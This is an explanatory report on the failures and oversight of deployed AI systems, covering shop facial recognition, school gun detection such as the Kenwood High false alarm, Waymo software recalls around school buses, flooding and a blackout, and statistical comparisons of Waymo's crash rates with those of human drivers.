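Bunnings, an Australian hardware chain, scanned the faces of everyone who entered 63 of its stores between November 2018 and 2021, hundreds of thousands of people, according to InDaily's *Bunnings hails landmark victory over use of facial tech* (2026). Australia's privacy commissioner ruled in 2024 that this broke the law, partly because scanning so many people went beyond what was reasonably necessary to deal with crime and threats.

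In February 2026 the Administrative Review Tribunal overturned the central finding. According to the National Law Review's *Mixed Blessings* (2026), the tribunal accepted that the serious threats to staff and customers meant the scanning fell under an exception to the usual rules on sensitive information. But after the ruling the privacy regulator, the OAIC, pointed out that Bunnings had failed to notify customers properly and should have carried out a "formal, structured and documented" risk assessment.

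Bunnings and Rite Aid both scanned customers' faces without properly telling them. The Australian case against Bunnings depended on whether the company could collect face data at all, while the American case against Rite Aid depended on what happened to people the software flagged. A shop could satisfy the Australian tribunal that it was allowed to collect the data and still have a watchlist full of blurry photos.

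### How software looks for guns

Weapon detection software splits video into still frames. A neural network trained on labelled pictures marks the objects it finds in each frame and scores how closely they resemble a gun, without needing a watchlist. If the score is above a threshold, the system sends an alert. A phone, an umbrella handle or a hand held at an odd angle can score highly in a single frame, particularly in poor light.

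Baltimore County's public schools, in Maryland, have used a system from Omnilert since 2023, which the district says covers more than 7,000 cameras. At one frame per camera per second, the software would check about 605 million frames a day, and a false alarm rate of 1 in 100 million frames would still produce about six false alarms daily. As with network attacks, real cases are so rare that most alerts will be false. The Baltimore Banner reported that staff have received thousands of Omnilert alerts, fewer than 1% of which required a call to the police.

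### The alert at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, was sitting outside Kenwood High School with friends after football practice, eating a bag of Doritos. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the official timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert sends an alert |
| 7:05–7:06 pm | Two school safety officials and a police liaison officer review it and cancel it |
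| 7:17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours |
| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Several officers pointed guns at Allen, handcuffed him and searched him. They found only the empty bag.

A company spokesperson said the lighting and other problems with the image made the bag look like a gun. But Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education, which investigated after several complaints, concluded that the system had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which held an unidentified object near his hip.

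The reviewers correctly dismissed the alert within two minutes. But the system also sends alerts to principals and other staff, and the district expects them only to be aware of the alerts. Kenwood's principal opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image. According to the inspector general, zooming in on a phone could make a user miss the cancellation message. The principal tried to reach the safety staff but noticed the cancellation only after speaking to the police, who had by then cleared the school grounds.

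The district and Omnilert both said the system had worked as intended. That is true of the detector and the reviewers but not of the messaging, because an alert reached someone who could summon armed police and did not yet know it had been cancelled. Sending alerts only to the reviewers until they had decided would have prevented this failure, but it would also delay warning people in the building if the gun were real.

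The inspector general advised the district to review how many people receive alerts, have everyone use the Omnilert app instead of text messages, and train staff twice a year. The district said principals had received training in person before the system went live, but could not produce attendance records.

The inspector general also found no racial bias, reasoning that the software analyzes objects and not a person's race. This is weak evidence, because the detector could still make more mistakes with, say, dark objects against dark skin. Checking this would require comparing false alarms between groups. Allen's grandfather asked whether the principal would have called the police about White students, which can't be determined by testing the software.

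### Testing, counting and redress

Buyers of these systems decide for themselves how much to test them. Rite Aid asked neither of its two suppliers for accuracy results and did not measure false alerts during its pilot, although one supplier's contract disclaimed all responsibility for misidentification. The Met had its system tested by the National Physical Laboratory and says the results showed no statistically significant bias, though others dispute that analysis. Essex Police paused its live cameras after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

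Outside checks are becoming more common in Britain. Winson reports in *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* that the ICO audited five police forces and made 107 recommendations. The government said in November 2026 that it would create an independent body that could pause police deployments, and would require forces to show independent evidence that their software does not discriminate by age, sex or race. Big Brother Watch objects that the promised codes of practice offer little legal accountability if someone breaks them.

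The organisation running the cameras usually tracks the results of alerts, if anyone does. The Met publishes its number of false alerts each year, but the government keeps no central record of arrests or convictions from live face recognition. Rite Aid's later system had a button for reporting a bad match, yet staff recorded no outcome for about two thirds of alerts between December 2019 and July 2020. The company could not have worked out its false alert rate from these records.

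Rite Aid made it harder for customers to challenge a match by telling employees not to reveal that it used face recognition. The settlement, which binds only Rite Aid, bars the company from using the technology for surveillance for five years and requires it to delete the photos and any algorithms developed from them. If it later uses a similar system, it must tell people when it adds them to a database or acts against them because of an alert, and it must investigate complaints and answer them in writing, according to the FTC.

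People wrongly arrested by police can sue, as Lipps, Dillon, Killinger and Osorio have done, but a lawsuit takes years and depends on showing that the police had too little other evidence. A shopper whom staff follow or turn away has a much smaller loss to claim for and may have no proof of an alert. Britain's planned codes are due to cover commercial users too, but William Webster, the country's biometrics and surveillance camera commissioner, has asked how anyone will enforce them, according to Biometric Update's *UK biometrics commissioner warns facial recognition oversight plans lack detail*. One of the four largest British supermarkets is tripling its use of Facewatch, a commercial face recognition system, according to Biometric Update's *UK Home Secretary pressed over delays to facial recognition legislation* (2026).

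## How a driverless car decides, and how an update can change its behaviour

A driverless car's software steers and brakes within a fraction of a second, and there is no driver to overrule it, whereas a security guard can ignore a face recognition alert. Much of the public evidence about failures in this software concerns Waymo, because the company has had to explain several defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator.

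### From sensors to steering

Many times a second, the software senses the car's surroundings, recognises objects, predicts what they will do, plans a path and checks it.

Waymo's cars carry cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a neural network that combines the readings from these sensors over time and identifies the objects around the car. The network has to be fast because a car at 30 mph travels 1.3 metres in a tenth of a second. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, gives the example of something appearing from behind a parked car.

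A slower model analyses the scene as a whole. Waymo trained it using Gemini, Google's family of language models, so that it could draw on general knowledge in rare situations. If a vehicle ahead is on fire, this model can signal that the car should turn round or take another route, even if the lane past the fire is clear.

The outputs of both models go to another network, which predicts where other road users will go and generates paths for the car. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) shows the same network producing both driving actions and predictions about others. The car needs predictions because the road ahead will have changed by the time it arrives. A car moving at 10 metres a second reaches a crossing 20 metres ahead in two seconds. In that time a pedestrian can walk 2.8 metres, enough to get from the kerb to the middle of the lane.

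A textbook way to choose between paths is to compare their expected losses, much as a lender does when it sets a cut-off. Suppose the software estimates a 5% chance that the pedestrian will step out. Driving on brings a loss of 1,000 if that happens and none if it doesn't, so the expected loss is 50. Slowing down brings a loss of 5 in either case, for the lost time, so the car slows. If an update lowered the estimate to 0.1%, driving on would have an expected loss of only 1, and the car would keep its speed. Waymo's networks learn their behaviour largely from examples, so the real calculation is less tidy than this. But a change in the predictions can still change what the car does, even if the rules for choosing a path stay the same.

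Separate software on the car then checks the chosen path, but it can catch only the problems it was built to detect. If it checked only for collisions, it would approve a path that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone.

Waymo uses a model called the Critic to search driving records for poor behaviour, then trains an improved version of its driving software on the examples. It tests each new version in simulation and releases it only if its safety process finds no unreasonable risk.

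### Stopping and asking for help

Waymo tells passengers that if the software cannot find a safe way to continue, the car pulls over or, if necessary, stops in the road. Waymo classes its system as Level 4 on the car industry's scale of automation. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, explains in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) that a Level 4 system does all the driving within set conditions and must be able to stop safely by itself.

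The software can also send a question to a person in a distant control centre, a process called remote assistance. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a question about which lane some oddly placed traffic cones close. The remote worker can look at live and recent video and a 3D picture of what the software has detected, then answer the question or suggest a path, which the software can reject.

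Remote workers answer questions from the cars, but don't watch them continuously or drive them. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), a signal typically takes about 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and a US control centre, and 250 milliseconds for centres abroad. The worker then has to read the question and look at the video. Remote assistance therefore suits a car that is waiting or moving slowly, but is too slow to help when a child runs into the road.

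### The conditions a car is approved for

A driverless car is designed to work only under certain conditions, which engineers call its operational design domain. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) includes restrictions on place, weather, time of day and types of road in its definition of the term. A company might approve its cars for city streets in light rain but not for freeways or snow.

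Narrowing these conditions is often the quickest way to deal with a defect, because it keeps the cars away from situations they can't yet handle. Waymo removed freeway trips in November 2026 after its cars repeatedly entered closed lanes (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). A year earlier, officials in Austin, Texas, had similarly asked Waymo to stop driving at the times when children were getting on and off school buses.

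### How two features led cars past school buses

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, and wait until the bus driver turns off the lights and folds the arm away. In late 2025, some of Waymo's cars stopped or slowed for school buses but then drove on too soon.

Waymo explained the cause in a filing with the regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software already had features to stop cars obstructing priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. On 20 August 2025, Waymo produced a release that changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly classify itself as obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle. The older features then moved it out of the way, past the bus.

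Suppose the rule tells a car to move if there is at least a 70% chance that it is obstructing a priority vehicle. Beside a certain school bus, the old method estimates the chance at 40%, so the car stays where it is. The new method estimates 75%, and the car drives on. The new method could still be more accurate overall, as in this invented test:

| | Correct with the old method | Correct with the new method |
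|---|---|---|
| 950 encounters with other priority vehicles | 855 | 912 |
| 50 encounters with stopped school buses | 50 | 25 |
| All 1,000 encounters | 905 | 937 |

The new method makes 63 mistakes instead of 95, but gets half the school buses wrong. An engineer who compared only the totals would approve it, and one who tested the obstruction rule with the old predictions would find nothing wrong. The problem appears only when the old rule uses the new predictions beside a stopped school bus.

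Waymo's repair prioritised staying stopped for a school bus over getting out of another vehicle's way. A later recall over freeway construction zones involved a similar conflict. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo blamed software that was "inappropriately prioritizing" the avoidance of other hazards, and failures to recognise the zones.

### From the first known event to the recall

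The NHTSA recall report gives most of the dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deploys the August release widely |
| 22 September | In the first known event, a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus and drives on before the stop arm has folded |
| 25 September | A car gets the first of 12 citations (traffic tickets) that Waymo links to the defect |
| October | Engineers investigate a rise in such events and find the cause |
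| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | A Waymo safety committee decides to issue a fix ahead of the normal schedule |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix in stages |
| 14 November | A car gets the last of the 12 citations |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles |

A recall is a formal notice to the regulator that a product has a safety defect. By the time Waymo filed this one, every affected car had been running the repaired software for more than three weeks, so the recall changed nothing on the cars. It did put Waymo's explanation on the public record and give NHTSA a specific repair to check. Waymo reported no collisions related to the defect.

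NHTSA began its investigation because of a media report about an incident in Atlanta, also on 22 September. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) reports that the car approached the bus from a side street and stopped. The car then drove round the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and continued down the other side past the stop arm. According to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, Waymo said the bus was blocking the driveway its car was leaving, and that the lights and stop sign were not visible from there. If so, that car may have had a different problem, since the recall concerns cars that stopped or slowed correctly and then gave too much weight to getting out of the way.

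Austin's school district used video from cameras on its school buses to identify cases of Waymo cars passing them illegally. Its bus drivers had not reported any, and it searched the video only after hearing about cases in Atlanta, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. By late November the district had documented 19 violations. The head of NHTSA's defects office cited them in an email to Waymo and asked whether the company had stopped driving at school pick-up times, whether it had fixed the software and whether it would file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo announced the recall on 5 December but refused to suspend service, saying its recent updates were enough, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

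A trial on a few cars could easily have missed the defect. According to NHTSA, Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week at the time. They received the 12 citations over about seven weeks, or roughly one every 1.2 million miles. At that rate, a trial of 100,000 miles would have had about an 8% chance of producing a citation, and Waymo would have needed 3.6 million miles for a 95% chance. Waymo would probably need fewer miles in practice, because its own monitoring can find events that nobody tickets, such as the one on 22 September. Engineers can also simulate thousands of school buses in a day, but they would think to do so only if they realised that a change in predictions might affect how cars behave around buses.

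### Did the fix work?

Waymo wrote to the Austin district on 5 November about "certain software updates", and the district recorded several more violations later that month. Those before 17 November are weak evidence against the updates, because Waymo was still installing them and those cars may not have had them yet. Later violations are harder to explain this way. The district's police chief said a violation on 1 December showed the changes had not resolved the problem, according to FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*. More followed on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. The district had counted 24 violations by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue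 to illegally pass school buses*.

At least one of these incidents had another cause. On 12 January a car stopped and sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus had active signals, and the worker wrongly answered no. A new rule about obstructing other vehicles could not have prevented that mistake.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. NHTSA wrote that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. It is investigating what caused the later incidents. It has not found that the repair failed, but the query could lead it to demand another recall. NHTSA kept the total number of incidents confidential in the document opening the query, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA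 Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

Most of the incidents could have come after a fix that worked fairly well, because the period after it was much longer. Suppose cars passed 20 buses illegally in the 10 weeks before a fix and 30 in the 30 school weeks after it. Then 60% of the incidents came after the fix, but the weekly number fell by half. If the cars also drove twice as many miles each week, the rate per mile fell by three quarters. Waymo's weekly mileage did roughly double between October 2025 and February 2026. The best measure would be the share of encounters with stopped school buses in which a car drove past. NHTSA asked Waymo in December 2025 how often each vehicle had met a stopped school bus, so the agency may be able to calculate this share, but the public cannot.

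Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. This is some evidence of progress, since Austin's cameras had been recording several violations a month. But the period includes the summer holidays, and a school district without cameras on its buses might never notice a violation. Waymo also said it would answer NHTSA's questions and wanted to keep discussing how recalls should work for software that companies can update over time, according to EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*.

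### Flooded roads and police hand signals

The school-bus defect appeared with an update, but other defects can go unnoticed for years until a car encounters the conditions that expose them. On 20 April 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. The software detected that the water might be too deep to cross, but the car slowed down and kept going. Waymo's recall filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), covers 3,791 vehicles and software going back to March 2022.

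The sensors had detected the floodwater, but the software's response was too weak. A test that measured only detection would have counted this as a success. Waymo changed its maps and weather restrictions the same day to keep cars off faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. This protects passengers only if Waymo can predict where flooding will occur. When NHTSA acknowledged the recall, the company was still working on a permanent remedy.

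In a crash on 8 May 2026, a Waymo car's software stopped following a police officer's instruction once the officer was out of view. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* summarises Waymo's account. Police were directing traffic by hand at a junction, and the car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Passing traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

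A human driver would normally remember the officer's signal and keep waiting. Software can do the same if it stores the instruction, but it must also detect when the instruction no longer applies, or the car might keep waiting at the junction after the officer has left. Waymo began installing an update in mid-September and finished on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. It filed its recall of 4,488 vehicles on 19 November.

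### When every car has the same driver

Cars that run the same software are more likely than human drivers to make the same mistake at the same time. If 1,000 people each have an independent 1% chance of mishandling an unusual junction, about 10 will get it wrong, and more than 20 almost never will. If 1,000 cars run identical software, and there is a 1% chance that it can't handle the junction, usually no car will have a problem, but 1 time in 100 they all will. The average is 10 in both cases, but a city can cope with 10 stuck cars far more easily than 1,000. Real cars approach a junction from different angles and in different traffic, so their errors overlap less than in this example.

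Repairs spread through a fleet in the same way. Waymo updated all 3,067 cars affected by the school-bus defect in 12 days, whereas ticketing one human driver does not improve anyone else's driving. Tickets do seem to work on the drivers who get them. A police official for the Austin schools told FOX 7 Austin that about 98% of drivers ticketed for passing a bus in the first semester did not get a second ticket. Waymo did much worse by that standard, but the comparison is unfair because cars running its software encounter far more school buses than any one person does.

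Many driverless cars needed help at once in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut that affected up to 130,000 customers knocked out traffic lights at major junctions. Videos showed Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

Waymo gave its own account of the power cut in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the software sometimes sent a remote worker a request to confirm that it was safe to go. The power cut produced so many of these requests at once that answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo did not say how many cars got stuck.

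A simple calculation shows how quickly such a backlog can grow. Waymo had about 70 remote workers on duty worldwide in February 2026, two months later. Suppose each request takes 30 seconds, so 70 workers can answer 140 a minute. If each car in the blackout drives for five minutes between requests, 140 answers a minute can keep only 140 × 5 = 700 cars moving. Any others have to wait:

| Cars in the blackout | Cars waiting at any moment | Time to get an answer |
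|---|---|---|
| 500 | about 45 | 30 seconds |
| 1,000 | 300 | about 2 minutes |
| 2,000 | 1,300 | about 9 minutes |

The number of cars, the length of a request and the time between requests are invented, and the calculation assumes that no other city needs help. Doubling the fleet from 1,000 to 2,000 makes each wait more than four times as long, because every extra car joins the queue. The same 70 workers could easily support 3,000 cars if each asked for help once an hour, because they would receive only 50 requests a minute.

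One car can sensibly ask a person for help when it is unsure and stay put until the answer arrives, but when many Waymo cars did this during a large power cut, they blocked streets. Waymo had introduced these checks early on, when it had fewer cars, and says they worked in smaller power cuts. As the large power cut went on, Waymo paused its service in the area, told the cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in groups.

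The company then began giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. In the example, if each car sent a help request every 20 minutes instead of every five, the same workers could keep 2,800 cars moving. But the cars then make some crossings without anyone double-checking, and if the software misjudges dark junctions, every car could make the same mistake.

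Updates like this deal with the last emergency and may not help in a different one. An earthquake could cut power, damage roads and disrupt the phone networks that connect cars to remote workers, all at once. Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should require a company that handles a blackout badly to prove it can handle an earthquake.

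## Crash rates: how driverless cars are compared with human drivers

Crashes are the harm that most people worry about, and Waymo's cars have much better crash statistics than human drivers. The size of the difference depends on which crashes, roads and drivers are compared. These statistics leave out the illegal school-bus passes, because Waymo reported no collisions from that defect.

### What a fair comparison needs

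A growing fleet can have more crashes each year even if its driving improves, so researchers compare crashes per million miles. US companies have to report their driverless cars' crashes to NHTSA, but not their mileage.

Crashes must also be defined the same way for driverless cars and human drivers. Records for human drivers come mostly from police reports, whereas until June 2025 driverless car companies had to report even contact that did almost no damage. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) mentions a report about a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot.

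Many crashes involving human drivers are never reported to the police. Waymo uses a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. If that is right, police record 68 of every 100 injury crashes, so dividing the police figure by 0.68 gives the full number. Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers with this correction, and would have about 74% fewer without it.

Another mistake is to compare crashes with crashed vehicles. In 2022, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles in 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A driverless fleet's crash rate is based on how many of its own vehicles crash, so it should be compared with the 3.3 figure. Compared with 1.9, a fleet as safe as human drivers would look about 70% worse.

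A fair comparison also requires human and driverless cars to be driving on similar roads. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, describes a driverless fleet in San Francisco that began in quieter areas. After it opened to paying customers, it drove mostly in busier places, where the expected human crash rate was over 30% higher than in the county as a whole. Waymo therefore gives more weight to human crashes in the areas where its cars drive most. It can't do the same for time of day, because the mileage figures for human drivers are annual averages.

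### Waymo's record to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo publishes these rates per million miles, regardless of who was at fault:

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
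| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The gap between Waymo's cars and human drivers is widest for crashes with other vehicles at intersections. Waymo's cars had 15 such crashes involving injury, while human drivers would have had about 404 over the same distance. The improvement was smaller for front-to-rear injury crashes, where Waymo's cars had 88 against an expected 169 for human drivers, perhaps because even a careful driver can be hit from behind.

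The rate for serious crashes rests on very few events. Waymo gives the difference as 55 crashes, or 94.82%, which implies 55 / 0.9482 = 58 expected crashes and only 3 actual ones. With so few, chance could have made the record look better or worse than the cars' true risk. The usual model for counts of rare events is the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of k crashes when the long-run average is μ:

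P(k) = e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!

The 95% interval for the average number of serious crashes runs from 0.62, at which three or more would happen only 2.5% of the time, to 8.77, at which three or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time. The true rate is therefore probably between 0.002 and 0.032 serious crashes per million miles, which means 85% to 99% fewer crashes than the 58 expected.

The interval accounts only for chance, and the human benchmark could also be wrong. If the benchmark were twice as high as it should be, the expected number of crashes would be 29 instead of 58, and the upper limit of 8.77 would still be 70% lower.

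Waymo's figures to March 2026 still implied 3 serious crashes, against 50 expected, so the count did not rise over the next 51 million miles. It may rise later, because Waymo takes injury severity from police reports and lists a case as unknown if it has not obtained the report in time.

### Why deaths need many more miles

Deaths are too rare to compare in the same way. Waymo does not publish a separate figure for them, saying its cars have not driven far enough for a statistically significant result.

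A simple formula shows how far is enough. If people die at a rate of r per mile, the chance of no deaths in n miles is e^(−rn). This falls to 5% when rn is about 3, so a fleet needs

n = 3 / r

miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is below r. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

*The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, applied similar reasoning to the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and arrived at 275 million miles without a death. A single death would raise the requirement to 4.74 / r, or 435 million miles. Showing that a fleet is better than human drivers, rather than just no worse, takes even more miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites a RAND estimate of 5 billion miles for a 20% improvement.

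The number of miles required also depends on what r counts. Driverless Future argues that researchers should count fatal crashes instead of deaths, which puts the requirement at 291 million miles. Human drivers in the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, excluding freeways. That is 2.2 involvements per 100 million miles, twice RAND's figure, partly because each vehicle in a crash is counted separately. At that rate, the rule of three requires only 136 million miles, and human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Waymo could therefore show a clear difference only if its cars had been in no more than one.

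Kalra and Paddock concluded in *Driving to Safety* that test driving alone cannot prove a driverless car safe before release, since the fleets of the time would have needed tens or even hundreds of years. At its pace in the spring of 2026, Waymo's fleet would drive 275 million miles in about 16 months. That mileage helps in judging the cars already on the road, but the software changes much faster. Suppose one version stays in use for six weeks and drives 24 million miles. At Waymo's overall rate, it would have 0.27 serious crashes on average. A version twice as dangerous would have 0.53, and the most likely number for both is zero. Waymo's crash rates combine all its versions, so one bad update could easily go unnoticed.

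### The insurance institute's study

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by car insurers. They started with 1,692 crash reports that companies had filed for July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that happened off public roads, had a person driving or did not involve a real crash, along with two that had too little information. This left 736 incidents.

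To account for unreported crashes, the researchers read the companies' crash descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22% of the crashes and counted both, which raises the crash rate for driverless cars. Sixty-four of the counted crashes involved Waymo cars with no human driver, over about 50 million miles.

| Area | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
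|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The 95% interval for the overall difference is 60% to 75% lower. The Austin figure is very uncertain because it comes from two crashes. The same Poisson calculation puts the true rate there between 0.4 and 13 per million miles.

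The San Francisco comparison is harder to interpret. According to the release notes for Waymo's data (Waymo, 2025), California's police records miss many crashes that only damage property, which would make human drivers there look safer than they are. For injury crashes alone, Teoh and colleagues found a much larger gap in San Francisco, about 76%.

Waymo reports an injury crash rate in the city 90% lower than that of human drivers, but much of that difference depends on its benchmark. The benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, adjusted for unreported crashes and for the dense streets Waymo's cars use. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, and found a rate of 1.27, or 1.87 after correcting for unreported crashes. Waymo's latest rate of 0.67 would be 64% lower than that corrected rate. Waymo's rate is lower than either benchmark, but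 the choice of streets changes the size of the difference far more than chance does.

The study's methods are independent of Waymo, but its mileage and crash descriptions come from the companies. Insurance claims are a useful cross-check because they do not depend on police reports. A study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re covered 25.3 million miles and found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. Compared with drivers of newer cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The small difference suggests that modern safety features, such as automatic braking, explain little of Waymo's advantage.

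### Crash types and empty cars

Even when a company publishes no mileage, researchers can study the kinds of crashes its cars have. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to sort companies' crash descriptions into the categories of a national sample of police reports. The share of crashes that involved a single vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on the definitions. Crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path also made up a smaller share, but this result was less robust.

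Jang also compared how often vehicles hit another vehicle from behind with how often they were hit. Among human drivers the ratio is 1, because each rear-end crash has one vehicle that strikes and one that is struck. For driverless cars it was 0.121, or about one strike for every eight times another vehicle hit them. Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often per mile than into the back of human-driven cars, which suggests that the low ratio isn't due to driverless cars braking abruptly and being hit more often. However, there were only 13 such crashes, so the difference could be due to chance.

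Companies write the descriptions, and their wording can affect the results. Of 26 crashes where the recorded point of contact showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle, the language model classified only 7 that way. Jang therefore used the recorded contact points for the ratio.

Driverless cars often travel empty, and an empty car has nobody inside to injure. Among crashes above a minimum severity, Jang found these shares with an injury:

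| | Share with an injury |
|---|---|
| Driverless cars, empty | 13.8% |
| Driverless cars, with passengers | 43.8% |
| All driverless cars | 28.1% |
| Human drivers | 65.6% |

The gap between human drivers and all driverless cars is 37.5 percentage points. Counting only cars with passengers narrows it to 21.8 percentage points, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap.

That doesn't mean 42% of Waymo's safety advantage disappears, because the gap concerns how often a crash injures someone, not how often crashes happen. As a rough test, if every Waymo crash had been as likely to cause an injury as those with passengers, the injury rate would rise by a factor of 43.8 / 28.1, from 0.67 to 1.04 per million miles, still 72% below the human rate. Trips with passengers may also differ from empty ones in route and speed. Waymo adds that airbags open whether or not anyone is in the car, and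 crashes in which they opened also fell by 82%.

### Which roads and which human drivers

Quartz reports that critics object that Waymo's cars drive only on mapped city roads and that the data include few of the most serious crashes. Waymo's comparison excludes freeway driving for both its cars and human drivers, because its cars have driven few miles on freeways. This makes the comparison fair, but it covers only surface streets and is not evidence that the cars are safe on freeways, where Waymo suspended trips in November 2026. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

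Streetsblog USA's *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) argues that average human driving is too low a standard for driverless cars. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so a driverless car could beat it and still drive worse than a careful person.

Impaired and distracted drivers would explain Waymo's whole advantage if careful drivers had the same rate as Waymo, 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. Everyone else would then have to account for at least 82% of human drivers' injury crashes, and drunk drivers alone are unlikely to do so. Nobody can calculate a crash rate for careful drivers directly, because the number of miles people drive while distracted or tired is unknown.

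Waymo replies that its cars drive about four times the share of their miles overnight that the average person does, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. Crash rates are higher late at night, so an all-day average could understate Waymo's advantage. Differences in speed could overstate it. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. These are shares of crashes, not miles, so they can't show how large either effect is.

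Rates per mile also don't account for any extra traffic that robotaxis create. If a robotaxi drove one empty mile for every mile with a passenger, its injury rate per mile with a passenger would double to 1.34. That would still be well below the human rate, but the comparison doesn't apply if the passenger would otherwise have walked or taken a train, because neither would have added car traffic.

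### The child struck in Santa Monica

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had got out of a car in a line of traffic and run into the road between that car and the SUV in front. The Waymo car was empty and travelling at 17 mph. It braked but hit her near its right headlight. She had minor injuries and walked to the kerb, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

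This crash counts as one minor injury in the crash statistics. To judge the driving itself, investigators can ask what a good human driver would have done. Waymo's model for this, NIEON ("non-impaired with eyes on the conflict"), represents a sober driver who is already looking at the danger. Engineers give the model and the driving software the same situation, then compare when each starts braking, whether it crashes, and how hard it hits.

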